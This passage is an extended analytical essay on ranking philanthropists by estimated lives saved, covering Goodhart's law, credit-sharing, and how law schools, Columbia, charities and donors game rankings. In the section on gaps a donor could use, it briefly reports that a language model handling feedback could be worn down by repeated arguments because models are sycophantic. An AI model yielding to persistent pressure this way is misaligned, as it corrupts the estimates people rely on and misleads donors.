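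So far the errors have been as likely to be too low as too high. One commenter suspected that weak evidence is also biased upwards, because the effects in poor studies often shrink or disappear when someone runs a proper trial. Another had compared the two kinds of study for development programmes and found almost no average bias with the best method (−0.025 standard deviations, not statistically significant). That result doesn't cover bias in which studies get published, and it has little bearing on catastrophes, for which there are no trials.

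The ranking still carries some information when the gap between two scores is wide. In the model with equal errors, a donor whose score is ten times another's has a 69% chance of having done more good. If the score is only twice the other's, the chance is 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. Two neighbours on the ranking therefore have little reason to care who is ahead.

### When a higher score can mean less good

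Overrating the leader is a fairly mild failure, because he is still the best bet. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask when the failure can be worse. They use the same equation, M = G + error, and assume that the error is independent of the goal, G. Then they ask whether M is still related to G among the candidates with the highest scores. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if selecting for even higher scores no longer improves G, and a strong one if it makes G worse.

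Whether the people at the top did the most good depends on tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a thick tail, since some people are a million times as rich.

When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, a score becomes only gradually less informative toward the top. In the model of donors above, the correlation between score and true impact, on the logarithmic scale, is 0.71 for everyone, 0.38 within the top tenth and 0.30 within the top hundredth. Average true impact keeps rising with the score, even at the top.

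The problem is worse when true impact has an upper limit and the measurement error has a thick tail. Suppose that true impact ranges from 0 to 100, and that only donors with scores above 100 get onto the list. A donor with a true impact of 60 needs an error of more than 40, and a donor with no impact needs an error of more than 100. With one kind of thick tail, errors above a given threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. The donors on the list with no impact would then have an average score of 150, higher than the average of 120 for those with a true impact of 60.

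The better donor is still about sixteen times as likely to get onto the list. But at a threshold of 10,000, both donors need almost the same error to qualify, so their chances are almost equal, and the people who qualify are hardly better than a random sample. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find this pattern in general when the goal's value is limited and the errors have a power-law tail, a common kind of thick tail. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal among those selected first rises, then falls back to the average for a random selection.

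They also offer a rule of thumb for how strictly it is safe to select. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal among all candidates, one should keep at least this fraction of them:

smallest safe fraction = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, a safe selection keeps about half of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, it keeps the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and no estimate of charitable impact comes anywhere near that.

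The rule would severely undermine the Impact List if it applied, but it relies on the strong assumptions that the error is independent of the goal and has a thicker tail. In the bell-curve model, where the correlation is 0.71, the rule would allow no selection at all, yet choosing the people with the highest scores works reasonably well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal and the error both have power-law tails, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. If the goal's tail is thicker, the measure keeps improving near the top, and the correlation approaches one. If the error's tail is thicker, the measure eventually becomes harmful, but perhaps only under extremely strict selection. In one of their examples, the harm begins at around the top one in four million.

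One reason to doubt that the error's tail is thicker in charity is that a donor's score depends on how much he gave as well as on how much good each dollar did. Fortunes have a very thick tail, and so do the gifts made from them. Researchers can usually find out the size of a large public gift fairly accurately, so much of the difference between a man who gave $10 billion and one who gave $1 million is real. That difference makes the goal's tail thicker without adding much error.

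For health programmes, there are also limits on how wrong an estimate can be. A charity can't prevent more malaria deaths than would have occurred, and someone can count the nets. Estimates for catastrophes have no such limits. Changing the horizon from a century to 10 billion years multiplied one gift's score by 90 trillion, so if the longtermist setting is mistaken, the error is nearly fourteen orders of magnitude. A bell curve with a standard deviation of one would almost never produce an error that large. The dangerous case is therefore most plausible for a list that mixes the two kinds of cause, where the top places could go to the donors whose scores depend on the most extreme assumption.

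A single wrong assumption can put a poor performer at the top of a ranking, even when the measure correlates well with the goal overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user, with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved 56,539.

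The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Measured in lives, a tenfold error is much bigger for a $1 billion gift than for a $1,000 gift, so the error depends on the goal. Taking logarithms removes that link but perhaps not others. For instance, a charity that achieves little may spend more on publicity and so mislead researchers more.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They found that for bell curves, the basic result still holds as long as the goal varies more than the error. The correlation at the top fades to zero, but the goal keeps rising with the score. They call this the benign Goodhart's law. In this case, a ranking would be bad at ordering its top ten but still good at finding people who had done far more good than most.

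In their second, more alarming case, the goal has a thin tail, the error has a thick one, and candidates with the lowest true value tend to have the largest errors. As selection gets stricter, the average goal among those selected falls towards zero, the lowest value it can take. Oddly, it falls faster if the error's tail is thinner. For very high thresholds, doubling the required score cuts the average goal to a quarter in one version and to a sixteenth in another where large errors are rarer.

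If the goal can also be negative, there may be no limit to the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has its thickest tail where the goal is worst. Choosing higher and higher scores then makes the results worse without limit. The case is artificial, but charity has something similar. A gift to a laboratory that hopes to make AI safe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe or bring one closer, and estimates of its value vary enormously. The most harmful gifts could be among those whose value is most overestimated.

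Majka and El-Mhamdi don't analyse the case where the goal has thick tails and the errors depend on the goal, which probably best describes a list of donors. We can therefore use their theorems to identify what to worry about, but not to determine whether the Impact List's top places are reliable.

### Two donors and the same hundred lives

Even perfect estimates can credit two people with saving the same lives. Suppose two donors fund a vaccination campaign that saves 100 people. If either donor had withdrawn, the campaign would have failed and all 100 would have died. By the usual definition of impact, each donor therefore saved 100 lives, which makes 200 in total, though the campaign saved only 100.

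One solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each donor gets credit for the average of what she adds when she joins, taken over every order in which the donors could join. The first to join adds nothing, and the second adds 100 lives. Each donor is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets credit for 50 lives, and the total equals the number of people saved.

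Counterfactual credit can also be too small. If three donors together save 100 people, and any two of them would have been enough, each donor gets zero credit because the other two would have saved everyone without her. The Shapley value credits each donor with 33⅓ of the lives saved.

The choice between these methods can change the order of a list. Suppose another donor saved 80 people by himself. Under counterfactual credit, he ranks below the two donors who shared a campaign, because each of them is credited with saving 100. Under the Shapley value, each of them is credited with 50, so he ranks above them.

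Which method is better depends on what someone wants to know. A donor deciding whether to withdraw from the campaign should usually think about the 100 people who would die. Suppose she could save 60 people on her own with the same money. If she compares 60 with her Shapley value of 50, she will leave, and 40 more people will die. But if the other donor has the same alternative and also leaves, they will save 120 people instead of 100. With counterfactual reasoning, each would have stayed in the campaign as long as she expected the other to stay. Donors in that position need to talk to each other, which they couldn't learn from either score.

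An advantage of the Shapley value for a public list is that it doesn't count any life twice. However, the publisher has to decide who took part. If the nurse who gave the vaccines was also indispensable, three people share the credit and each gets 33⅓ lives. Adding the scientist who developed the vaccine reduces each share to 25. A donor who saved 30 lives alone would then rank above the campaign's donors, even though they did nothing differently.

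Olds instead multiplies each gift by a charity's average effectiveness, which in practice divides the credit in proportion to money. If the two donors gave equal amounts, they would get credit for 50 lives each, the same as their Shapley values. But suppose the campaign cost $500,000 and one of them gave only the last $10,000, without which it would have collapsed. She would get credit for 2 lives on the list, 50 by Shapley value and 100 counterfactually. Dividing credit this way is simple and avoids double counting within a charity, but it undervalues the person who makes a project possible.

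Double counting can come back when one donor gives money through another. Warren Buffett has given billions of dollars to the Gates Foundation. A publisher who credited Buffett for those gifts, and Gates for everything the foundation paid for, would count the children helped by Buffett's money twice.

### Whether a rough ranking beats ranking by dollars

Supporters can admit all of this and still point out that existing lists of donors, which rank people by dollars given, are worse. Those lists avoid errors in estimating effectiveness only by treating every charity as equally effective, which we know is false.

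The comparison depends on three quantities, which we can measure on the logarithmic scale as before. Donors differ in how much they give, and their charities differ in how much good a dollar does. The third quantity is the researchers' error about that effectiveness. If the three are independent, an impact score tracks true impact better than dollars do whenever

error variance < E + E²/D

where E is the variance in true effectiveness and D is the variance in the size of gifts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The right-hand side is always larger than E, so a supporter doesn't need good estimates to win this argument. It is enough that at least half of the variance in estimated effectiveness is real.

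If gifts and true effectiveness both vary by one order of magnitude, the correlations with true impact are as follows:

| Typical error in effectiveness | Ranking by dollars | Ranking by impact score |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| A factor of 10 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| A factor of 100 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Ranking people by estimated good and ranking them by dollars work equally well when the typical error in the estimates is a factor of about 26. Estimates can therefore be quite bad and still improve on dollars, which is a strong point in the supporters' favour. Crediting Leona Helmsley's $5.2 billion for dogs with anything like the lives that money could have saved is a bigger mistake than most researchers would make.

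The argument is strongest when the differences between charities are large and fairly well known, as with concert halls and vaccination campaigns. It is weak when the charities are about equally good, because the estimates then add mostly noise. The formula also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are about the same size for every cause. A list that includes both vaccination and preventing human extinction violates the second assumption and perhaps the first. Supporters would have a stronger case if they compared donors within global health, or within AI safety, instead of ranking them all together.

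The two uses of a list also need different kinds of accuracy. To teach visitors how much charities differ, as Olds hoped in *Proposal*, the list only has to identify roughly which causes do much more good than others. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the man in seventh place belongs in twelfth, but it does matter if donors are competing for those places. If a donor gives another $50 million to pass a rival whose score is 10% higher, that gap is probably too small for the estimates to detect, though his money will still help people.

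The comparison with dollars also assumes that the size of the errors is fixed. Once donors and charities know how researchers calculate the scores, they can look for the largest errors in their favour.

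## What people do to climb a ranking

American law schools have had decades to look for errors of this kind. US News & World Report, which publishes the best-known American college rankings, has ranked law schools every year since 1990, and applicants, employers and alumni follow the results closely. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how the rankings had affected the schools. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they interviewed deans, other administrators and professors, visited schools and looked at admissions statistics. Reactivity means a change in people's behaviour that comes from measuring or ranking them. Their later book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), draws on more than 200 interviews.

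### How law schools responded

Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms behind the changes. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a belief and so make it true. Suppose two schools are equally good, but chance puts one in 30th place and the other in 38th. Strong applicants choose the school in 30th place, so the next year its students have better test scores and it deserves its higher rank. Rankings affect reputation in much the same way. When Espeland and Sauder were writing, surveys of academics, lawyers and judges supplied 40% of a school's score, and few of these people knew much about most of the schools they rated. Many probably relied on the last ranking they had seen.

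The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a single scale. A school that trains lawyers for a poor rural region does a different job from one that sends its graduates to Wall Street, but ranking them together makes the first look like a worse version of the second.

Schools responded to the US News rankings in three ways. They moved resources, for instance by shifting scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, and by printing glossy brochures for the people who answered the reputation surveys. They redefined work, so that careers officers who used to advise students now spent much of their time tracking down graduates to record who had a job. They also gamed the rules. Some schools admitted applicants with low scores only as part-time students, whose scores US News didn't count at the time. Others asked professors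 to take leave in the spring rather than the autumn, when US News counted the faculty.

Interviews can't show how common each trick was, and a dean whose school has fallen in the ranking has a reason to blame it. But many of the people interviewed described embarrassing things their own schools did, which they are unlikely to have invented.

Law schools compete for a limited supply of students with high scores, so when one school wins such a student with a scholarship, another loses her and the legal profession is no better off. A donor who buys malaria nets to pass a rival doesn't reduce the number of nets the rival buys, which is a point in favour of an impact ranking. Olds hopes donors will respond to a ranking by moving resources in this way. The other two responses are less welcome. A foundation's staff could spend their time documenting old grants instead of finding good new ones, and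 donors could learn what the researchers fail to check.

### Columbia's figures

US News bases 80% of a college's score on numbers the college collects itself. Columbia University did extremely well on those numbers. It entered the ranking in 18th place in 1988 and climbed to a tie for 2nd by the 2022 edition. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, compared the university's figures with other records, including its public directory of classes, and published the results as *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022).

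| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | What Thaddeus found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | Part of a class-size measure worth 8% | 82.5% | Probably 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest usual degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most about 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1%, from Columbia's own report to the federal government |

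He also argued that Columbia's stated spending on teaching included a substantial part of the $1.2 billion a year that its medical centre spends on treating patients. And he noticed a problem that accurate data wouldn't fix. The 69 members of the Columbia College faculty without the highest degree included a Nobel laureate, and a university that wanted to report that all its faculty had that degree would have a reason not to hire people like that.

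In September 2022, Columbia University admitted in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and degrees. The new figures were 57% for small classes, from a later term than the data used in the ranking, and 95.3% for degrees. Columbia then fell to 18th. The corrections may not explain the whole fall, because Columbia had submitted no data that year, and colleges that don't submit data usually rank well below their reputation, according to Drozdowski's *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* (2022). The next year Columbia withdrew from the ranking. In 2025, without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $9 million to former students who argued that they had overpaid for their education. The agreement covers about 22,000 people, who would get about $273 each if all of them applied, according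 to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025).

Thaddeus checked four of Columbia's figures about students and faculty, and each discrepancy favoured Columbia. If errors were independent and equally likely to help or hurt, all four would help only one time in sixteen. Somebody may have lied, but honest staff could produce the same pattern. If an office double-checks every disappointing number and accepts every flattering one, nearly all the errors that remain will be in its favour.

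### Charities with no overhead

Charities are a closer comparison for a list of altruists, because donors have judged them for decades by one number, the overhead ratio. American charities report their spending on a public tax form, Form 990, which separates programme spending from overhead (administration and fundraising). *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) cites a 2001 survey in which more than half of American adults thought overhead should be 20% or less. Respondents also cared more about the overhead ratio and financial transparency than about whether a charity's programmes worked.

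Many charities report spending nothing on fundraising, which is hard to believe. In *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*, Wing, Pollak and colleagues found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions did so, as did nearly a fifth of those that raised more than $5 million. A later study by the Scripps Howard News Service, described in Nonprofit Quarterly, found the same claim on the forms of 15,389 organisations, or 41% of those with budgets of $1 million or more.

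A charity whose volunteers do its fundraising may truthfully report no fundraising costs. To rule out this explanation, *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) studied only nonprofits that had hired telemarketing firms, whose fees appear in state records. In 16% of cases, counting each organisation once per year, the nonprofit reported no fundraising costs, and in another 20% it appeared to report too little.

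They illustrate one way of doing this with an invented charity that spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. A telemarketing firm then collects $25,000 for it, keeps $18,750 as its fee and hands over $6,250, which the charity spends on programmes. The rules require the charity to report the whole $25,000 as income and the fee as a cost. If it reports only the $6,250 it received, the fee disappears:

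with the fee: ($10,000 + $20,000 + $18,750) ÷ $115,000 = 42% overhead
without the fee: ($10,000 + $20,000) ÷ $96,250 = 31% overhead

The charity has done the same work either way, but it looks much more efficient in the second version.

Gregory and Howard studied four youth charities that reported overhead of 13% to 22% but actually spent 17% to 35%. In another article called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa surveyed nonprofit managers more broadly, using a technique for sensitive questions. Each person reports only the sum of their answers to several questions, which hides the individual answers, but comparing groups given different questions reveals the average answer to the sensitive one. The three researchers estimate that managers may lower their reported overhead by about 10 percentage points.

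False overhead figures do more harm when charities also spend less than they need to. Gregory and Howard argue that this happens in a cycle. Funders expect unrealistically low overhead, so charities spend too little on it and report even less than they spend. Funders then come to see such low figures as normal and expect the same or less next time. In one youth network, programme staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand because its computer systems were so poor. Another charity spent about 31% of the value of a government grant on administering it, though the funder allowed only 13% for indirect costs.

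Lecy and Searing (2014), in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, looked for the cycle in tax forms from 1985 to 2007. Average reported overhead fell from 20.9% of spending to 18.3%, a drop of $26,000 a year for an organisation with a budget of $1 million. Administration fell from 19.1% to 15.3%, while fundraising, through which charities compete for donations, rose from 1.8% to 3%. The share of budgets that went to ordinary staff wages also fell, while the share for executives rose. The decline in overhead was fairly slow, at 2.6 points in 22 years, and Lecy and Searing can't tell how much of it was real and how much came from changes in reporting.

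*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle: Does Overhead Spending Really Impact Program Outcomes?*, a study of American arts charities from 2008 to 2018, found that results improved as overhead rose to a certain level and got worse beyond it. A charity above that level would do more good by cutting overhead, but donors who always prefer the lower figure will also push charities already below it to cut. In 2013 Berger, Harold and Taylor, the heads of three organisations that give donors information about charities, tried to stop this with an open letter, *The Overhead Myth*, which told Americans that overhead was "a poor measure of a charity's performance".

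Supporters of impact rankings can say that this is why donors need a better number, such as cost per life saved. That is much closer to what donors should want, and a charity can't lower its true cost per life by underfunding itself if that makes its programmes worse. But donors see only the published cost, which a charity can lower by no longer checking for problems. Suppose a charity with a budget of $1 million spends $900,000 on handing out nets and $100,000 on checking whether families use them, and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. It then stops checking and spends everything on nets. If nothing else changes, it will save 222 lives at $4,500 each, and researchers may well publish that figure. But if families use the nets 30% less because nobody visits, it will save only about 156 lives, at a true cost of over $6,400 each.

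### Giving to one's own foundation

A rich donor has an easier way to climb a ranking than any charity has. He can transfer shares to a foundation he controls or to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets him take his tax deduction now and recommend grants later. Either way, he keeps some say over how the money is used, so most compilers of donor rankings have to decide whether to count the transfer as a gift.

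In 2020 Forbes stopped giving credit in its philanthropy score for money held in donors' foundations and began counting only what the foundations had paid out. According to Inside Philanthropy, researchers divided each person's lifetime giving by current net worth plus that giving. Anyone above 20% got a five, the highest score, and anyone below 1% got a one, the lowest. If a man has $10 billion left after moving $3 billion into his foundation, and it has paid out $50 million, he gets a one for giving 0.5%, whereas counting the transfer would give him 23% and a five. Only ten of the 400 people on the list got a five that year, according to Global Citizen, the campaign group that worked with Forbes on the score.

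*Do the Forbes Philanthropy Scores Give Foundation Donors Too Much Credit?* (2022) argues that the new rule is still too generous, because a foundation's payments can include trustees' salaries, investments and some administrative costs. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How We Value Charitable Contributions Matters* calls the rule too strict, because the score undervalues long-term investment and anonymous grants from donor-advised funds, which researchers can't trace to a donor.

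Both complaints have some merit. A foundation that waits may have good reasons, such as a vaccine that will be ready in five years, and a rule that counts only payments would encourage it to spend on something worse today. But for a long time, a foundation that is waiting looks the same as one that will never give. Candid's *Charitable gifts may not actually be gifts yet* discusses a $10 billion payment to a foundation. A ranking of gifts in 2020 had counted the payment in full, although only 8% of the money had gone to charities. The ranking's publisher counts such payments but not the grants the foundation later makes, which prevents it from counting the same money twice. It kept the rule for its list of 2024's biggest donors, as *How the Chronicle Compiled Its List of the Top 50 Donors* (2025) explains. Donors therefore get full credit as soon as they pay a foundation, and no further credit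 when the money reaches charities.

Forbes went back to a looser rule with True Net Worth, which credits Elon Musk's transfers to his own foundations in full, as Olds does for the donors on his list. At $5,000 per life, Musk's $19 billion would count as 3.8 million lives, most of which would depend on grants that nobody has made yet. The $500 million that has reached people in need would count as 100,000.

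### Gaps that a donor could use

Olds named most of his list's gaps when he announced it, which was honest but also saves anyone who wants to exploit them some trouble. Each gap would reward a different kind of behaviour:

| What the list leaves out | What a donor could do to rise |
|---|---|
| Harm done outside donations | Make money in a harmful business and give some of it away |
| Fungibility, meaning whether a gift only replaces other people's money | Pay for something that another funder was about to pay for |
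| The difference between average and marginal effect | Give to a famous charity that has little use for more money |
| Private gifts | Prefer gifts that come with publicity and good records |
| Whether a foundation has spent its money | Transfer shares to a foundation and make no grants |

Exploiting fungibility may be the most tempting of these because it feels like generosity. Suppose a charity that saves lives for $5,000 each needs $10 million a year, and a large funder always covers the last $4 million. A new donor offers the $4 million first and gets credit for saving 800 lives. The charity's budget doesn't change, and the funder spends its $4 million on its next-best option, which saves lives for $20,000 each. The new donor has really added 200 lives, but he has no reason to check and the charity has no reason to tell him.

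Olds thinks private gifts are a small problem, since publicity usually benefits both donors and charities. That is plausible for total giving, but the people most likely to keep their gifts private are those who care least about their rank, so leaving out private gifts favours people who compete for a high rank.

Charities could also try to change the estimates. Olds would like to use feedback from users to improve them, but he has said that a fully automated process for handling it would be exploitable because language models are sycophantic. A charity's press officer could submit argument after argument until the model accepted one. If she got it to lower the charity's estimated cost per life from $10,000 to $5,000, she would double the credit for every gift its donors had ever made to it. While Olds reviews the arguments himself, she has to persuade him too, but the list then depends on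 his willingness to keep reviewing them.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's place on the list

Sam Bankman-Fried, the kind of donor Olds had hoped to see more of, went into finance to give his earnings away. By mid-2022 his Future Fund had made more than $130 million in grants and investments, much of it aimed at preventing catastrophes. That November his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed when customers asked for their money and about $8 billion was missing. After his conviction for fraud, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

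If the Impact List had existed in October 2022 and $100 million of Sam Bankman-Fried's money had gone to AI safety, he would have had credit for about 730,000 lives, at the list's later default of $137 per life. The list would not have included FTX customers' deposits, because it counts only donations. The 2026 site excludes the proceeds of crime, but no researcher would have known to apply that rule before FTX collapsed. The rule also doesn't cover legal harm, which is what several of Olds's readers complained about.

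A list of donations has another weakness here, because a failed gamble can't lower a person's score. Suppose somebody bets $1 billion of his customers' money on a coin toss that will double it or lose it, and plans to give away any profit. The bet makes nothing on average. But if he wins, he gives $1 billion and saves 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, and if he loses, his score stays the same. The bet therefore raises his expected score by 100,000 lives, while his customers bear the whole loss.

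Leaving Bankman-Fried out is sensible, since nobody should be able to climb a list of altruists by stealing, but it changes what the list measures. Some of his grants paid for real research, and a strict account of impact would count their benefits and subtract the harm of the fraud. It would also subtract gifts that were later given back, such as the roughly $27 million that Effective Ventures, a charity that supports effective altruist projects, agreed to return to the company's creditors. Removing him altogether treats a place on the list as an honour he has forfeited, which is hard to reconcile with Olds's remark that appearing there doesn't celebrate anyone.

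Bankman-Fried's giving helped make him look trustworthy. In messages to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, shortly after FTX collapsed in 2022, he agreed that he had needed to be good at talking about ethics because reputations partly depend on it. No ranking of this kind existed then, and nothing suggests that he committed fraud to outrank another donor, but a high place on a respected list could also help someone else who needs customers' trust.

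### When the ranker has something to gain

The people who publish a ranking may also distort it. From the early 2000s the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments took it seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree calling for Russia to rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

In 2017 a draft of the World Bank's next *Doing Business* report ranked China 85th. The Bank was then asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Staff altered some of China's data, and the published report ranked China 78th, the same as the year before. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, concluded in 2021 that senior leaders had pressured the staff. It named Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, as one of those leaders, and she rejected the finding.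 The investigators also found irregularities in the figures for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in a later edition. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

China gained seven places without changing a law. The ranking was vulnerable because its publisher needed something from the countries it ranked, and a list of donors could easily have the same problem. An organisation that wants to rank altruists needs money, and its most likely funders are rich donors who care about effectiveness, whom it would also tend to place near the top. Olds has said that a couple of funders offered him grants and that he hadn't yet accepted any. If he took money from a donor who then came first, he might be unable to convince anyone that he had done the calculations honestly, even if he had. Decisions with no right answer, such as whether to count transfers to foundations, would be a subtler problem,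 because any choice would move his funder up or down.

### Gaming without bad intent

Most of the behaviour described so far involves people who know, or should know, what they are doing. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who also worked on the paper about proxy failure, argues in *Proxyeconomics* (2022) that competition can produce much the same result without such people. He simulates agents who compete on a proxy. Some of their practices serve the shared goal better, while others mainly raise the proxy. Agents who fall too far behind drop out, and newcomers copy the practices of those who did well, with small variations. Practices that raise the proxy therefore spread whether or not anybody chose them for that reason.

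A simplified example shows how quickly this could happen. There are 100 equally good charities, and 20 of them happen to use an accounting method that makes their cost per life saved look lower. Every year donors abandon ten of the charities that look expensive, and ten new ones open and copy the method of those that look best. After eight years all 100 use that method. Nobody has lied, and the charities are no more effective than before, but the average published cost per life saved has fallen.

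Keating and colleagues found that the nonprofits that failed to report telemarketing fees tended to be small and to have less accounting expertise, and concluded that ignorance explained at least part of the misreporting. Wing and colleagues describe one organisation whose tax form showed no fundraising costs although its audited accounts showed more than $500,000. Almost a year later, nobody there had noticed. Another organisation lost a grant because its form showed overhead above 30%. The form had left out the value of donated office space and services, and by normal accounting standards the figure was 12%. Only the second organisation lost money through its mistake, so only it had an urgent reason to correct its books.

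The agents in Braganza's simulations also care about the goal itself, which limits the drift. They end up somewhere between doing what they think is right and doing whatever wins. When competition is fierce, they can get stuck there, which he calls lock-in, because anyone who returned to better practices alone would fall behind. Charities that report their overhead honestly are in roughly this position.

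The argument applies much better to charities than to billionaires. A charity that looks expensive may have to close, but a donor who comes last on the Impact List keeps his fortune and can go on giving as he likes. If donors follow the list, the strongest pressure will probably fall on little-known charities that never asked to compete.

### Telling improvement from gaming

Some organizations climb a ranking by really improving. When a law school hires more teachers to improve its student-faculty ratio, its students do have more teachers. Even the overhead ratio can reveal some scandals. Lecy and Searing mention the Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two-thirds of its budget on fundraising, and any donor who looked up that figure would have been right to give elsewhere. Critics who call every response to a ranking "gaming" can't explain what a good response would look like.

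The test of a higher score is whether the thing it stands for has also improved, whatever the person's motive. Bed nets bought out of envy still work. A sincere donor's total may double because his favourite charity changed its accounts, even though he has done no more good than before. Researchers can sometimes check for a real improvement by looking at something the ranking doesn't count.

Researchers for the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking asked local experts how long procedures such as getting a construction permit should take under the law. In separate surveys, the World Bank asked managers how long the procedures had actually taken. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the two in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015) and found that the legal times were a poor guide to what companies experienced. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by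 rewriting its rules without shortening the time companies actually waited.

Some people climb a ranking by changing who gets counted. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates from heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. A surgeon could lower his death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues distinguished these effects by following elderly heart attack patients in general, including those who never had the operation. They found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. Some patients were better matched to hospitals, but results got worse overall, especially for the sickest. Someone who looked only at patients who had surgery could have concluded that publishing the death rates saved lives.

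The equivalent for a list of donors would be to track the people the gifts are meant to help, and all the money that reaches a cause, instead of one donor's total. Suppose a donor's score rises from 10,000 lives to 30,000. A researcher finds that 12,000 of the increase came from shares he moved into his own foundation, 4,000 from reclassifying a charity he had supported for years, and 4,000 from a new grant for vaccinations. If no other funder was waiting to pay for the vaccinations, and surveys in the district find that more children are now vaccinated, then a fifth of the increase was improvement. The changes behind the other 16,000 also raised his rank but have so far helped no one.

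## Whether public recognition produces more good

Olds's plan works only if donors who want admiration respond by doing more good. Supporters expect people to give more because of image motivation, the wish to be seen by others or by oneself as a good person. Critics expect crowding out, in which a new reward weakens an existing motive. Most experiments have measured only how much people give, but a ranking could also change which charities they choose, how long they go on giving, and why they give.

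### What people infer from a good deed

Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, showed how this might happen even if nobody becomes less generous. In their model, people do good because they care about the result, the material reward, and what others will think of them. Observers see the deed but must guess the mix of reasons behind it.

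In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 40 are generous. Thirty of the generous adults give blood, and nobody else does. Everyone who gives blood is therefore generous, while only 10 of the 70 who don't give are, or 14%. So by giving blood, a person raises other townspeople's estimate of the chance that she is generous from 14% to 100%.

The hospital then offers $50, and 15 people who only want the money join in. Now 30 of the 45 donors are generous (67%), compared with 10 of the 55 others (18%). The gap in reputation has shrunk from 86 percentage points to 48. Suppose that 20 of the original donors don't need $50 and came partly for the admiration. They stop coming because there is now less of it. That leaves 25 donors, down from 30 before the hospital offered money. Of these, 10 are generous, as are 30 of the 75 others. Both shares are 40%, so people can no longer judge someone's generosity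 by whether they give blood, and the 20 have no reason to return.

If the money had attracted 25 people instead of 15, the hospital would have ended up with 35 donors and the payment would have worked. Whether a reward backfires in the model depends on how many people it attracts and how many it puts off.

Bénabou and Tirole also let people choose how much to give. In a simple version, everyone cares equally about looking generous, nobody minds looking greedy, and generosity is unrelated to love of money. Average giving is then

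average giving = g + m × y + i × s, where s = 1 ÷ (1 + n² × y²)

Here g is average generosity, m is how much people value money, y is the reward for each unit given, and i is how much people care about looking generous. The term s measures how much an observer's opinion of someone improves with each extra unit given. It equals 1 when there is no reward and shrinks as the reward grows. It shrinks faster if n is large, meaning that people differ more in their love of money than in their generosity. With g = 4, m = 1, i = 15 and n = 0.2, the results are:

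| Reward | From generosity | From the reward | From image | Average giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| 15 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

Any reward between about 2 and 13 makes people give less than they would with no reward. The generosity column stays the same because Bénabou and Tirole assume that people's underlying values are fixed. Donors in their model give less because the reward reduces the admiration they get for giving, but they care about the cause as much as before.

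Bénabou and Tirole find support for this in an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to become blood donors. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did, but 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity instead. Among men the figures were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the increase with payment was not statistically significant. The model predicts roughly this pattern if women care more than men about being seen as compassionate. But each group had only about 40 people, and there was no sign that payment discouraged the men.

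An impact ranking pays donors nothing, so the part of the model about publicity is more relevant. If everyone cares equally about looking generous, more publicity increases giving. But if some people care about it much more than others, and observers can't tell who they are, publicity also gives observers some reason to suspect that any good deed was done for image. At high levels of publicity, the giving that people do for their image then grows only with the cube root of publicity, so eight times as much publicity doubles it. More publicity still increases this giving, but by less and less, so the model only partly supports critics of rankings.

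A high rank may also bring customers, invitations or useful friends, as Bankman-Fried's reputation did. Those benefits act like the $50 in the blood drive. Once readers suspect that donors profit from their rank, a high rank is weaker evidence of generosity, and a donor who gave partly to look generous may lose interest.

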